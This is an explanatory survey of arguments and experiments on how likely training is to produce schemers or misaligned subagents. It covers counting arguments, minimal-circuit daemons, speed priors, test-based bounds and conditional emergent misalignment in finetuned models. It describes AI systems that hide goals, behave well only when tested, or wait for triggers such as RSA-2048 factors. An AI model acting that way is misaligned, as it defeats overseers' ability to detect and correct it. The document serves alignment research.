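*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a common way to judge how likely a trained system is to have the wrong aim if it turns out to be an agent. The argument is that a search will probably return an X if it draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific aim to score well, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because good behaviour in training helps it achieve that aim. There seem to be more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument, which is that a system could become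 a schemer in many ways, so people should take the possibility seriously.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn general rules. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 training problems right, and almost all of them give wrong answers on new problems. If training were equally likely to return any of these functions, the network would fail on new problems, but it learned to solve many of them.

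Belrose and Pope cited experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent the bad functions. When these researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on certain examples, they got networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new data. In one comparison, ordinary training found a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though nearby settings of the same network's parameters scored below 53%.

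Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how people divide up the outcomes. For example, if the only options are "it rains tomorrow" and "it doesn't", each gets 50%. Dividing "it doesn't" into "sunny" and "cloudy but dry" lowers the chance of rain to a third, even though there is no new evidence about the weather.

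They also questioned whether an AI system has a separate aim that can be changed while everything else stays the same. They thought training would more likely produce a collection of habits, some of which people might describe as an aim. Even an explicit inner score may not describe what the whole system does. Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a large number of plans, the one it picks might be to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That plan would score very well because it exploits a flaw in the classifier, not because it is a cunning way to avoid lawsuits. The example counts against scheming, but it doesn't show that the system would do what people want, since the planner would still be useless.

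### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Hubinger and others replied that a good counting argument shouldn't weight every function equally. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more such settings. For example, a network might have 30 parameters that can each be 0 or 1. If a general rule for addition fixes 10 of them, the other 20 can take any values, so 2²⁰ settings implement the rule. If a list of memorised answers fixes all 30, only one setting implements it. Counting settings therefore favours the general rule by about a million to one, and correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

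One commenter argued that counting solutions and comparing program lengths give the same answer. A program that ends at "the goal is" could take its aim from whatever random bits come next in memory. It would be shorter than a program that specifies a helpful aim, and almost all its possible aims would be wrong. The calculation is the same as with 23 bits of aim, where the number of versions makes up for the length of each.

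Another commenter asked what counting solutions adds once simplicity determines their weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but people can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%. The same commenter described a study by Langosco and colleagues (2023) of a video game in which the coin the player had to collect was always at the right-hand end. The trained system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few percent of the training games fixed this, even though countless strange aims would still have been consistent with all the training games.

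The commenter who linked counting to simplicity replied that the game player couldn't have been scheming. A capable schemer would collect coins in training no matter what it wanted, so changing the games wouldn't eliminate its real aim. But the commenter conceded that counting provides negligible evidence if we have other reasons to rule out scheming by a system that understands its situation.

Belrose and Pope's criticism is a sound objection to giving every function equal weight, but it doesn't show that misaligned aims are rare. Success on new problems is evidence only about behaviour on those problems, and a system that answers correctly only to avoid correction could do just as well on them. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. This is a judgement based on several arguments, including ones about the kinds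 of function that neural networks tend to learn, and not a derived bound.

The probability that a classifier contains a misaligned subagent is the probability that it contains a subagent at all, multiplied by the probability that such a subagent is misaligned. Counting aims helps estimate only the second factor. If one digit classifier in a million contained an agent and 99.9% of those agents had the wrong aim, the overall chance would still be slightly below one in a million.

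### Wheaton's estimate for deceptive alignment

In 2023, David Wheaton instead considered the order in which training is likely to produce the abilities that deception requires. He concluded that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely to emerge by default in transformative AI. In his account, a deceptive system needs goals about the outside world that extend beyond the current round of training. It must also understand what its trainers want and know that it is a model in training.

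Wheaton assumed that developers would first train a system to predict large amounts of text, then train it on many tasks with human feedback. Text prediction scores each word separately, so Wheaton saw no reason for a model to develop long-term goals at that stage. He also thought knowing it was a model in training would rarely help the model predict ordinary internet text.

Long-term goals and knowledge of the situation each help a system deceive its trainers only if it already has the other. Gradient descent changes a network in whatever direction improves its results immediately, so the possible benefits of having both wouldn't lead the network to develop either one. Training could still produce either one if it were useful for reasons other than deception.

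The next stage of Wheaton's argument depends on whether a model understands what its trainers want before it develops long-term goals. A model that has learned from huge amounts of text may already understand instructions and ordinary ethical limits. If it doesn't yet have long-term goals of its own, human feedback can direct it towards following them. But a model that develops a long-term goal first might later learn to hide it.

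Feedback can correct a wrong goal only if training includes situations where an honest model with that goal would behave differently from one with the right goal. Wheaton argued that the story of deceptive alignment already assumes such situations, since otherwise the system would have nothing to hide. He expected developers to train models for long-term goals eventually, but only after training them on shorter tasks. If they rewarded long-term success much earlier, or if models learned about their own training sooner than he expected, his reasons for the low estimate would be weaker.

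The estimate also depends on how closely the conditions are connected. Suppose deception requires four conditions, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four is about 0.8%. But if the first has a 30% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are present, the chance is about 15%. A training method that encourages several conditions together could therefore make deception much more likely. These numbers are illustrative and are not Wheaton's.

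His estimate doesn't cover every misaligned subagent. He excluded systems that manipulate people to maximise their reward directly. The estimate also doesn't cover the simulated person inside a predictor, because that person can have the wrong aim without deceiving anyone.

### Measuring solutions instead of counting them

Researchers can test some assumptions about neural networks by training many of them. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020) describes experiments with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a common form of gradient descent that uses small batches of data. The experiments test whether SGD produces each function about as often as random parameter settings would, counting only the settings that fit the training data.

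For each experiment, the researchers started a network with random parameters and usually trained it until it labelled every training example correctly. They then recorded its labels on a separate test set. They typically repeated this with 10,000 to a million networks and counted how often each set of test labels appeared. This estimates how likely different results are under a real training procedure, with no need to choose a programming language or assume that all functions are equally likely.

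The method can't yet put a useful limit on the chance of a misaligned subagent. The researchers would expect to see a one-in-a-billion result only 0.001 times in a million training runs. More importantly, they identify a function by its labels on the test set, so a network with a misaligned subagent would count as the same function as a harmless network if both labelled every test example correctly. To tell the two apart, they would need a way to look inside each network and recognise a subagent. Repeating the experiment a million times would also be far too expensive for the largest AI systems.

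In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from an existing network and estimate the probability that a random parameter setting would produce similar behaviour. This probability depends on how much of the space of possible settings produces such behaviour. If the probability is 2^(−10,000), then 10,000 bits is a kind of description length for that behaviour. They connect their work to minimum description length, the principle of preferring explanations that allow shorter descriptions of the data.

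Scherlis and Belrose use expected KL divergence instead of the training loss to decide which networks behave similarly. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, so it separates networks that the training loss might not, such as two that make equally good predictions overall but give different answers to individual questions.

Suppose someone had two equally accurate digit readers, one with a misaligned subagent and one without, and found volumes of 2^(−10,020) and 2^(−10,000) respectively. The network with the subagent has about a millionth of the other's volume. This is the same calculation as with program length, but the number comes from a neural network instead of an arbitrary programming language. The volumes must also be measured very precisely, since a 1% error in a figure of 10,000 bits is 100 bits, five times the difference between the two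 networks.

Even a precise measurement would describe only the region around one example. To set an upper limit on the chance of a misaligned subagent, researchers would have to include every other region that contains one, and they might not know about many of these. The volume also gives the chance of drawing a network from the region at random, but training follows a path from a starting point and may favour some regions more than their size suggests. If a harmless network and one with a hidden subagent gave the same probabilities on every question tested, their KL divergence on those questions would be zero, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

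In its list of research problems, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks which choices of architecture and training method most strongly favour helpful or deceptive behaviour. An answer could help engineers choose a safer search without calculating an absolute probability. They would still need evidence that the effect holds for deception they can't easily detect.

Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, has worked on a more theoretical approach called the agent structure problem. The problem is to determine when a system that performs well in many different environments must also have the internal structure of an agent. A huge lookup table could behave the same way without that structure, so a theorem would need to limit the length of the system's description. Altair has proposed a formalisation, but it is a long way from a proved bound. Such a theorem would identify conditions under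 which agents are likely, while a safety case for a digit reader needs conditions under which they are very unlikely. The theorem would also have to cover the agent's aims, since an agent that wants to label digits correctly could have the same structure as one that wants something else.

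## Whether choosing the smallest circuit rules misaligned subagents out

A simplicity prior can make a misaligned subagent less likely, but it never rules one out. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether a different selection criterion could reduce the chance to zero. A search that always returned the smallest circuit that solves a problem would reject any candidate with even one unnecessary component.

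A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits and returns one bit. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The wires form no loops, so each gate computes its output once per input to the circuit. The minimal circuit for a problem is the one with the fewest gates that solves it to a given standard. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour with a certain accuracy could be a daemon, or misaligned subagent.

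He suspected not. Suppose a circuit of 10,000 gates reads digits. An agent in the circuit uses 9,000 gates to work out which digit an image shows and the other 1,000 to decide whether to report it honestly. On every test image, it concludes that honesty will keep it in use. An engineer could replace those 1,000 gates with a fixed "yes" and get the same labels with 9,000 gates, so the original circuit was not minimal. The new circuit also can't turn dishonest later, because no part of it decides whether to be honest.

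Christiano didn't think the answer mattered much, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simple solutions and not only efficient ones. But he wanted a strong argument that a method is safe, not just a method that seems to work in practice, and he thought people had unusually clear intuitions about this case. A proof that minimal circuits can be daemons would have interested him even more. He also saw a possible middle result, an argument that captures why people worry about daemons but clearly doesn't apply to minimal circuits. That would remove the known reason for concern without proving that the circuits are safe.

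The criterion is theoretical, because computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists for finding how small a circuit can be. Such a method would break the one-way functions that modern cryptography relies on.

### Undefined terms and obfuscated agents

The more serious of the two difficulties Christiano named was that nobody had a precise definition of "daemon" or "optimisation". He expected work on the problem to produce better definitions, and thought it was often right to choose definitions that make the theorem provable.

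The discussion under his post shows how hard this is. One participant considered counting a circuit as containing a daemon if it optimises more than the problem requires. But suppose the problem is to predict an agent that picks a random action 5% of the time. The smallest circuit that predicts it well won't store the random actions. It will output what the agent would have done without them, and those outputs will serve the agent's goals better than the agent's own actions do. The proposed definition would therefore count this harmless predictor as containing a daemon.

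The other difficulty is that the parts of a computation can be too entangled to separate in practice. The digit reader was easy to shrink because its 1,000 scheming gates were separate from the rest. But cryptographers can scramble a circuit so that it still works and nobody can feasibly tell which gates do what. If a daemon were scrambled this way, no efficient procedure could turn the circuit into a smaller one that solves the same problem. The natural way to prove that the smallest circuit contains no daemon would be to give such a procedure.

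A commenter correctly objected that the procedure doesn't have to be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. Christiano had ruled out only efficient constructions. But most of the obvious strategies are efficient constructions, and nobody in the discussion offered an inefficient one.

### What an agent can learn from the agents it simulates

Another way Christiano put his intuition was that if a daemon does real work on a problem, the part doing that work is itself a smaller circuit inside the larger one. He referred to Jessica Taylor, who had explored this idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017).

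Taylor imagined an agent that wants to design a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might provide one that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve the aliens' aims. Taylor found this strange because the agent runs the whole simulation, so it wasn't clear why thinking about aliens who think about rockets should work better than thinking about rockets.

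She built a small mathematical model in which it does. A rocket design is a string of bits, and its first bit determines whether it is treacherous. A hash function scrambles the string in a way that is very hard to reverse, and the design succeeds if the result starts with 100 zeros. Finding a successful design by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or 10³⁰, while checking one takes a single calculation. The agent starts out knowing no successful designs, but the aliens know some and give it a treacherous one. The agent checks that the design works and then builds it, because it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery.

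The trick works only because the aliens know something that the agent doesn't. An agent with the same knowledge could ignore them and pick a harmless design. Taylor argued that an ideal agent should have that knowledge, since it performs every step of the aliens' reasoning itself. Christiano regarded minimal circuits as an easy version of Taylor's problem. A circuit is minimal only if no smaller circuit can do the same task, including one that extracts the aliens' knowledge by a method nobody could find.

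Later the same month, Taylor qualified her argument, saying it was probably right in some cases but probably not in general. She now expected the most efficient agents to contain daemons and to devote part of their resources to defences, much as an animal does to its immune system.

Taylor thought such defences don't necessarily put an agent at a disadvantage, and compared daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but then it can't gather food, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any organism that lived as whales do would have to spend resources on similar protection.

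The overhead could still be large. Suppose an agent gives goals to subagents, which give goals to their own subagents, and extra checks make each level 10% slower. With ten levels, the whole system takes about 2.6 times as long, and with thirty levels about 17 times. Taylor was unsure how realistic this example is. If her later view is right, the smallest circuit for a hard enough problem might contain daemons along with the gates that restrain them, which is the opposite of what Christiano hoped.

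### Two proposed counterexamples

Readers of *Open question* also tried to construct minimal circuits that misbehave. One example starts with a circuit that predicts what Christiano will say after n steps of thought, where n is 1, 2 or 3. The circuit could simulate him for three steps, at 1,000 gates a step, and use another 50 gates to select his answer after step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always returns his answer after the third step. This is accurate as long as the simulated Christiano keeps his answer from step n on every input that might be part of training. On other inputs, he could use the extra steps to pursue his own aims.

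Someone replied that if his answer never changes after the first step, a one-step circuit with only 1,000 gates would do just as well. The reply is right about the example as stated, but a small change fixes the example. Suppose some training questions do take him three steps, and he holds his answer fixed only after he has used the n steps allowed. The circuit then needs all three steps, and his policy makes the selector unnecessary. It might be possible to remove the part of him that recognises training questions, but if he thinks as a neural network does, that part may also affect his ordinary answers, which would make it difficult to remove cleanly.

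The other example is a series of games in which a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves and then plays the best response. The opponent knows the later games will be different, so in the training games it simulates another agent and plays that agent's moves. It chooses an agent whose style has a best response that is easy to exploit. The smallest circuit that predicts these moves also contains the simulated agent. The player wins the training games but loses the later ones.

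In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent could play rock in every training game and scissors later. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games always outputs "rock" and contains no agent, but a player who relies on it plays paper and loses. The harm comes from the opponent's control over the training data, which no choice of circuit can fix.

Both examples involve predicting an agent, so it isn't surprising that the circuit contains one. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems with an agent built into them, perhaps by assuming that the problem is "generic" in some sense. This restriction is reasonable for digit reading, but it also excludes his own first example, predicting a person's behaviour, which clearly has an agent built in.

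### Upstream and downstream daemons

A comment by Wei Dai led Christiano to narrow his claim. Suppose someone wants the smallest circuit that leaves as many descendants as a human does, in a certain range of environments. One circuit could work out in each situation what would help its descendants, but that takes a lot of reasoning. A smaller circuit could aim directly for things that usually help, such as tasty food and friends. It would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped.

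Christiano agreed that this was important and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon aims for something that causes good performance in training, as eating and making friends caused people to have descendants. A downstream daemon aims for a result of good performance. For example, it may perform well because it wants to survive and only good performers survive.

Minimising the number of gates works against downstream daemons, because a smaller circuit can skip the reasoning they need to get from their own aim to the task. But it favours upstream daemons, whose aim is a shortcut that saves gates. Christiano accepted that his intuition could plausibly apply only to downstream daemons.

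This would still be worth having, because he considered downstream daemons much harder to deal with. In Hubinger's maze example, a system that wants to reach the green arrow is an upstream daemon, and engineers can discover this by moving the arrow. A downstream daemon that wants to survive until nobody is watching will head for the exit in every test it recognises as a test. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely, but was fairly optimistic about finding them by testing systems in a broad range of situations. Wei Dai was less optimistic, because engineers may not know what to do when a test fails, and a less careful project may overtake them while they work it out.

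A daemon can also change from one kind to the other. Christiano noted that people at MIRI and elsewhere usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. A capable upstream daemon already has gates for planning how to get food or friends. It might use the same gates to think about who is testing it and why, which would add little or nothing to the circuit's size.

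### Hubinger's reduction

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which Hubinger wrote at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor, challenged the narrower hope that minimal circuits can't be downstream daemons. Hubinger argued that a minimal circuit may contain a learning procedure, and that what this procedure learns may be deceptive even if the circuit has no unnecessary gates.

His argument makes two assumptions:

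1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well on average first searches for a good policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the policy that the circuit finds is deceptive.

The tasks might all have the form "classify this image according to these labelled examples", with one task supplying photographs of mushrooms, another X-rays, and another letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. Suppose a ready-made classifier takes 1,000 gates per task, while a general learning procedure takes a million gates however many tasks there are. For 100 tasks, storing the classifiers takes a tenth as many gates as the learning procedure. The two methods take the same number of gates for 1,000 tasks, and for 10,000 tasks the learning procedure takes a tenth as many as the classifiers. This is the same trade-off as in the run-time optimisation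 model, with gates in place of bits of tuning.

The formal part shows that a single task can have the same effect as the whole set. Suppose there are N tasks, and write Jᵢ(π) for the reward that a circuit π can expect on task i. The first assumption concerns the smallest circuit for which

(J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + J_N(π)) ÷ N > α

where α is the required standard. Hubinger combines the tasks into one large task that starts by picking one of the originals at random, each with probability 1/N. From then on, the situations, actions and rewards are those of the task picked, and nothing leads from one task to another. The expected reward on the combined task is therefore exactly the average in the formula. The same circuits meet the standard, so the same circuit is the smallest. By the second assumption, it runs a deceptive policy whenever the bad task comes up. The minimal circuit for the combined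 task is therefore deceptive.

Christiano's intuition fails here because minimality applies to the circuit as a whole and not to the policies it finds. A learning procedure that needs little computation doesn't have to find policies that also need little. If it finds them by looking for short programs that fit the examples, it inherits the risks of favouring simplicity. Hubinger expected fast learning procedures to favour simplicity to some degree if most real data have simple explanations. He pointed out that the circuit is in a sense aimed at the task, since it looks for a policy that solves it, but its outputs may still serve other aims.

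A circuit also has the same gates on every input, so it must have enough to run the largest policy that any of the tasks requires. On an easier task, some of those gates are spare, and a policy could use them to scheme without making the circuit larger.

### Whether the smallest circuit would really learn

One reader of *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works for any property, such as sometimes returning the number 7. The proof also doesn't require the circuit to search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks has a property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property. The converse is trivial, because a set can consist of one task.

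Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it. He answered that he included the story about search to make the assumptions plausible, and that he would be much less confident of similar assumptions in other settings. This is a fair reply, but it means that the conclusion depends entirely on the assumptions. The second assumption is that some fast learning procedure is already unsafe. Hubinger proved that if this is so, and the smallest circuit uses such a procedure, then minimality gives no protection.

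Another commenter challenged the first assumption, asking why the circuit wouldn't just contain the right policy for each task. Engineers use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier directly, but a direct program would be faster if they could find it. Choosing the fastest solution should then remove the inner search for the same reason it removes scheming. If there are several tasks, the program could identify the current one and run the policy stored for it.

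Hubinger's reply distinguished the smallest circuit from the fastest program. A program can store a huge lookup table and read only one entry, but a circuit has to include gates for every entry. For an input of 30 bits, a full table has more than a billion entries. A standard conversion turns a search of t steps into a circuit with roughly t² gates, so a search of 10,000 steps needs about 100 million gates. The search loses this size advantage if its number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the input.

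He also gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, so no table can cover them, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. The commenter conceded that a table would not be the best solution, but still expected the fastest one to be a collection of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly.

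Bowl-shaped functions give some support to both sides. If the function always has the form ax² + bx + c, with a positive, its lowest point is at x = −b/2a. For 3x² − 12x + 5 this gives x = 2 without any search. No such formula covers bowls of every possible shape. The first assumption therefore depends on how varied the tasks are, and it is quite plausible for a circuit that has to learn from whatever examples it receives. The 2022 objection that inner search wastes computation counts against the assumption where tasks have useful shortcuts. A digit reader has one fixed task and no new examples to learn from, so Hubinger's argument gives little reason to worry about it.

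In 2021, Christiano called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. But he also asked whether the search for minimal circuits ever produces the deception itself, or whether the deception always comes from some other search. In Hubinger's example, it comes from the inner search. If the search for minimal circuits never produces deception itself, penalising computation might still be part of a safe method.

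### Penalising the computation that training uses

Real training can't find minimal circuits, but it can favour candidates that use less computation. Researchers call this preference a speed prior. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, a 2022 post written under Hubinger's mentorship, argues that a speed prior should disfavour deceptive programs because they spend computation on making plans and checking whether they are still in training, which doesn't improve their performance.

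The post distinguishes penalising the most computation a program uses on any task from penalising the average. Suppose half the tasks are hard and need 100 units of computation, while the other half are easy and need 20. An honest program that stops when it finishes averages 60 units. A program that spends the spare 80 units scheming on every easy task averages 100. Both use a maximum of 100, so only a penalty on the average favours the honest program. Choosing the smallest circuit has the same weakness as penalising the maximum, because all of a circuit's gates are available on every input.

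Ordinary training applies neither penalty, because a standard network performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are. The post discusses several ways to add one. Engineers could train larger and larger networks, starting with a very small one, until one performs well, but the post dismisses this as requiring far too much computation. They could let a small network run repeatedly on its own output and allow more rounds only when it needs them. Or they could attach an output to each of several layers and reward the network for answering at an early one.

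A network that was already deceptive could undermine the last method by doing badly on the early outputs so that training gave it more time. Memory is another weakness, because a program that can store its conclusions between tasks needs to work out only once that it should behave well. Tests for deception help, because a deceptive program has to spend extra computation to pass them.

A speed prior's most basic limitation is that it only makes slower programs less likely. In the discussion of his 2019 post, Hubinger described a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factorised. Its trainers can't produce that input, so no test would reveal the problem. Recognising the factors takes little more than one multiplication. Christiano's criterion would exclude this model if it had even one more gate than necessary, but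 real training could easily miss such a small difference.

### Combining speed with simplicity

A strong preference for speed may select a lookup table, since that may be the fastest program that does well in training, even though it is useless on new inputs. The 2022 post suggests also testing candidates on new inputs and rejecting those that fail. A commenter replied that most of the programs that passed would be the same tables with just enough extra entries to pass the new tests.

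Favouring short programs as well would exclude the tables. One standard measure adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so that doubling the time costs one bit. An invented example with three programs that do equally well in training shows how much depends on the exchange rate:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Cost at 1 bit per doubling | Cost at 3 bits per doubling |
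|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000,000 | 2¹⁰ | 1,000,010 | 1,000,030 |
| Direct program | 5,000 | 2²⁰ | 5,020 | 5,060 |
| Misaligned agent | 4,990 | 2²⁵ | 5,015 | 5,065 |

The misaligned agent ranks first at one bit per doubling, but the direct program ranks first at three bits, with the table still far behind. Some range of exchange rates may well exclude both tables and agents, but finding it would require knowing the lengths and running times of programs that nobody has written. The post notes one reason for optimism, which is that a program that checks whether it is still in training needs extra code as well as extra time, so favouring simplicity may penalise some forms of deception too.

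### Making an inner search inherit the guarantee

Even a perfect speed prior would not solve the problem of the inner search Hubinger described, which he called "forwarding the guarantee". He asked what objective would lead a minimal circuit to search only for minimal circuits.

One suggestion is that a penalty on running time may already do this. The policy that an inner search finds runs inside the same network, so a slow policy makes the whole network slow. Training could then adjust the inner search to select fast policies. This requires a penalty on the computation each task actually uses, since a fixed set of gates receives the same penalty whether or not the policy needs them. The penalty also covers only what the policy does in training, so a policy that begins to scheme later would not be penalised for it.

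Christiano proposed a different approach in his 2021 comment. Suppose engineers have a search method that never produces deception and works about as well as the alternatives. They use it to find a forecasting model, which then runs its own unsafe search for a small predictor that fits some past data. People have to judge the resulting forecast about the distant future, which they can't check, and their best evidence is that the predictor did well on the past data. If the model had used the safe method instead, people who understood the reasons for that method would trust the forecast more, so their judgements would reward the model for searching safely.

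This depends on people seeing how the model reached its forecast, and on the safe method being competitive at both levels. Christiano thought it totally unclear whether anything like a speed prior could work recursively, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't deter researchers from such approaches.

Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022. Richard Ngo's retrospective on alignment research, *What just happened* (August 2026), links to Christiano's question but doesn't discuss minimal circuits. Ngo considers it an important insight that a learned policy can have goals separate from its training objective. He argues that most alignment research has since given up on such conceptual progress in favour of engineering, and that agent foundations is the only subfield that still consistently aims for it. One commenter, who had contributed to an early result in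 agent foundations, replied that the field has little connection to aligning the AI systems companies are now developing.

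## Bounding the chance by testing and by cautious learning

Engineers can test whatever a search returns, even without a proof that the search excludes misaligned subagents. If a digit reader labels 10,000 test images without a harmful error, this puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to make one.

Suppose the reader fails with probability p on each image. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

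(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one failure.

This limit is often too loose to be reassuring. A reader that fails 3 times in 10,000 and handles a million images a day would fail 300 times a day. To get the limit down to one in a billion, engineers would need 3 billion tests without a failure.

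The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- The test inputs are a random sample of the inputs that the solution will meet in use.
- The tests are independent. A hundred nearly identical images of the same 7 are worth little more than one.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The solution behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

A misaligned subagent could break the last assumption. Suppose all the test images come from a public collection whose images have a distinctive grey border. The subagent labels these images correctly but mislabels one in ten of the images customers send. The formula still gives a limit of 3 in 10,000, although the true rate is 1 in 10. A million more tests from the same collection would lower the limit to about 3 in a million without changing the true rate.

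Engineers could remove the border or mix test images with real ones. That would defeat this subagent, but not one that waits for a certain date or for the factors of RSA-2048.

### Behaviour that standard tests miss

A solution can pass its tests and misbehave later without having a hidden plan. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembles part of their training data.

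Developers sometimes finetune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a narrow set of examples. If the examples show bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, the model may also start to give hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested three proposed remedies for it, including mixing the bad examples with good ones.

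In one experiment, researchers finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was normal. They then asked eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The same remark about a road trip produced none.

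The eight ordinary questions amount to 800 clean tests, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.4%. This limit is fair for those questions, but the rate on the fishing question was more than 20 times higher.

Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction but only 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%.

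The second remedy was to train on good examples after the bad ones. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model that had learned from insecure code looked almost entirely aligned on the standard questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The extra training greatly reduced the problem, but a developer who ran only the standard questions would think it was gone.

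The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate. The researchers used it on examples that teach GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question has an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model did so in 31% of its answers to such questions. Most inoculated models almost never did so by default. When the prompt included the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate rose to nearly 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also made them identify as Hitler at substantial rates, and a tester would be unlikely to guess that this instruction was a cue.

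These experiments are small and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. A learned association between a cue and a type of answer is enough to explain the results, so they do not show that an agent recognised a test and chose to behave well in it. But the experiments are good evidence that standard questions can fail to reveal behaviour a model learned in training. The researchers found the cues because they knew what was in the training data. Testers would know far less about which cues to try on a model trained on a large part of the internet.

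### Whether a subagent exists and whether it does harm

It is easy to confuse the probability that a solution contains a misaligned subagent with the probability that a solution containing one does harm on a given input. Estimates from program length or from counts of solutions concern the first probability, while the 3/n limit concerns the second.

If nothing else causes harm, they combine as follows:

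P(harm on an input) = P(solution contains a misaligned subagent) × P(harm on an input, if it contains one)

Suppose a solution has a 1% chance of containing a misaligned subagent that would do harm on one input in 1,000. The chance of harm on a given input is then 1 in 100,000, so a million inputs would lead to 10 harmful outputs on average. But because the same solution handles all the inputs, there is a 99% chance of no harmful outputs and a 1% chance of about 1,000.

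A clean test record reduces the chance of a subagent only if a subagent would probably have failed the tests. The table shows how 10,000 clean tests change an initial chance of 1%, assuming that solutions without a subagent never fail.

| How often a subagent would fail a test | Chance that it passes all 10,000 | Chance that one exists after the clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | About 1 in 2 million |
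| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.99% |
| Never | 100% | 1% |

The tests almost rule out a careless subagent and provide no evidence about one that always passes. The 3/n limit is the same in all three rows.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Ordinary sampling will rarely catch a subagent that fails one test in a million, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates without running millions of tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) called this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They pointed out that if the failure rate is far below 1/n, n random samples almost always contain no failures, so those samples can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

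One approach is importance sampling, which draws test inputs from a distribution where failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for how often such inputs were drawn. Suppose a model fails half the time when an input contains a certain word and never otherwise, and one input in 100,000 contains it. The true failure rate is 5 in a million. A tester could put the word in half of 1,000 test inputs and see about 250 failures. The word is 50,000 times more common in the test than in use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. The estimated rate is 250 ÷ 50,000 ÷ 1,000, or 5 in a million, from only 1,000 tests.

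Testers usually don't know the word in advance, so they need a method for finding inputs that lead to failure. Wu and Hilton tried two. They counted it as a failure when the model chose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output.

- The simpler method measures how much each possible input token raises the model's score for the target token. It makes the helpful tokens more common, draws new inputs and repeats. It treats each position in the input separately.
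- The other method starts from one input and changes a token at a time, preferring changes that raise the target's score. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only when they appear together.

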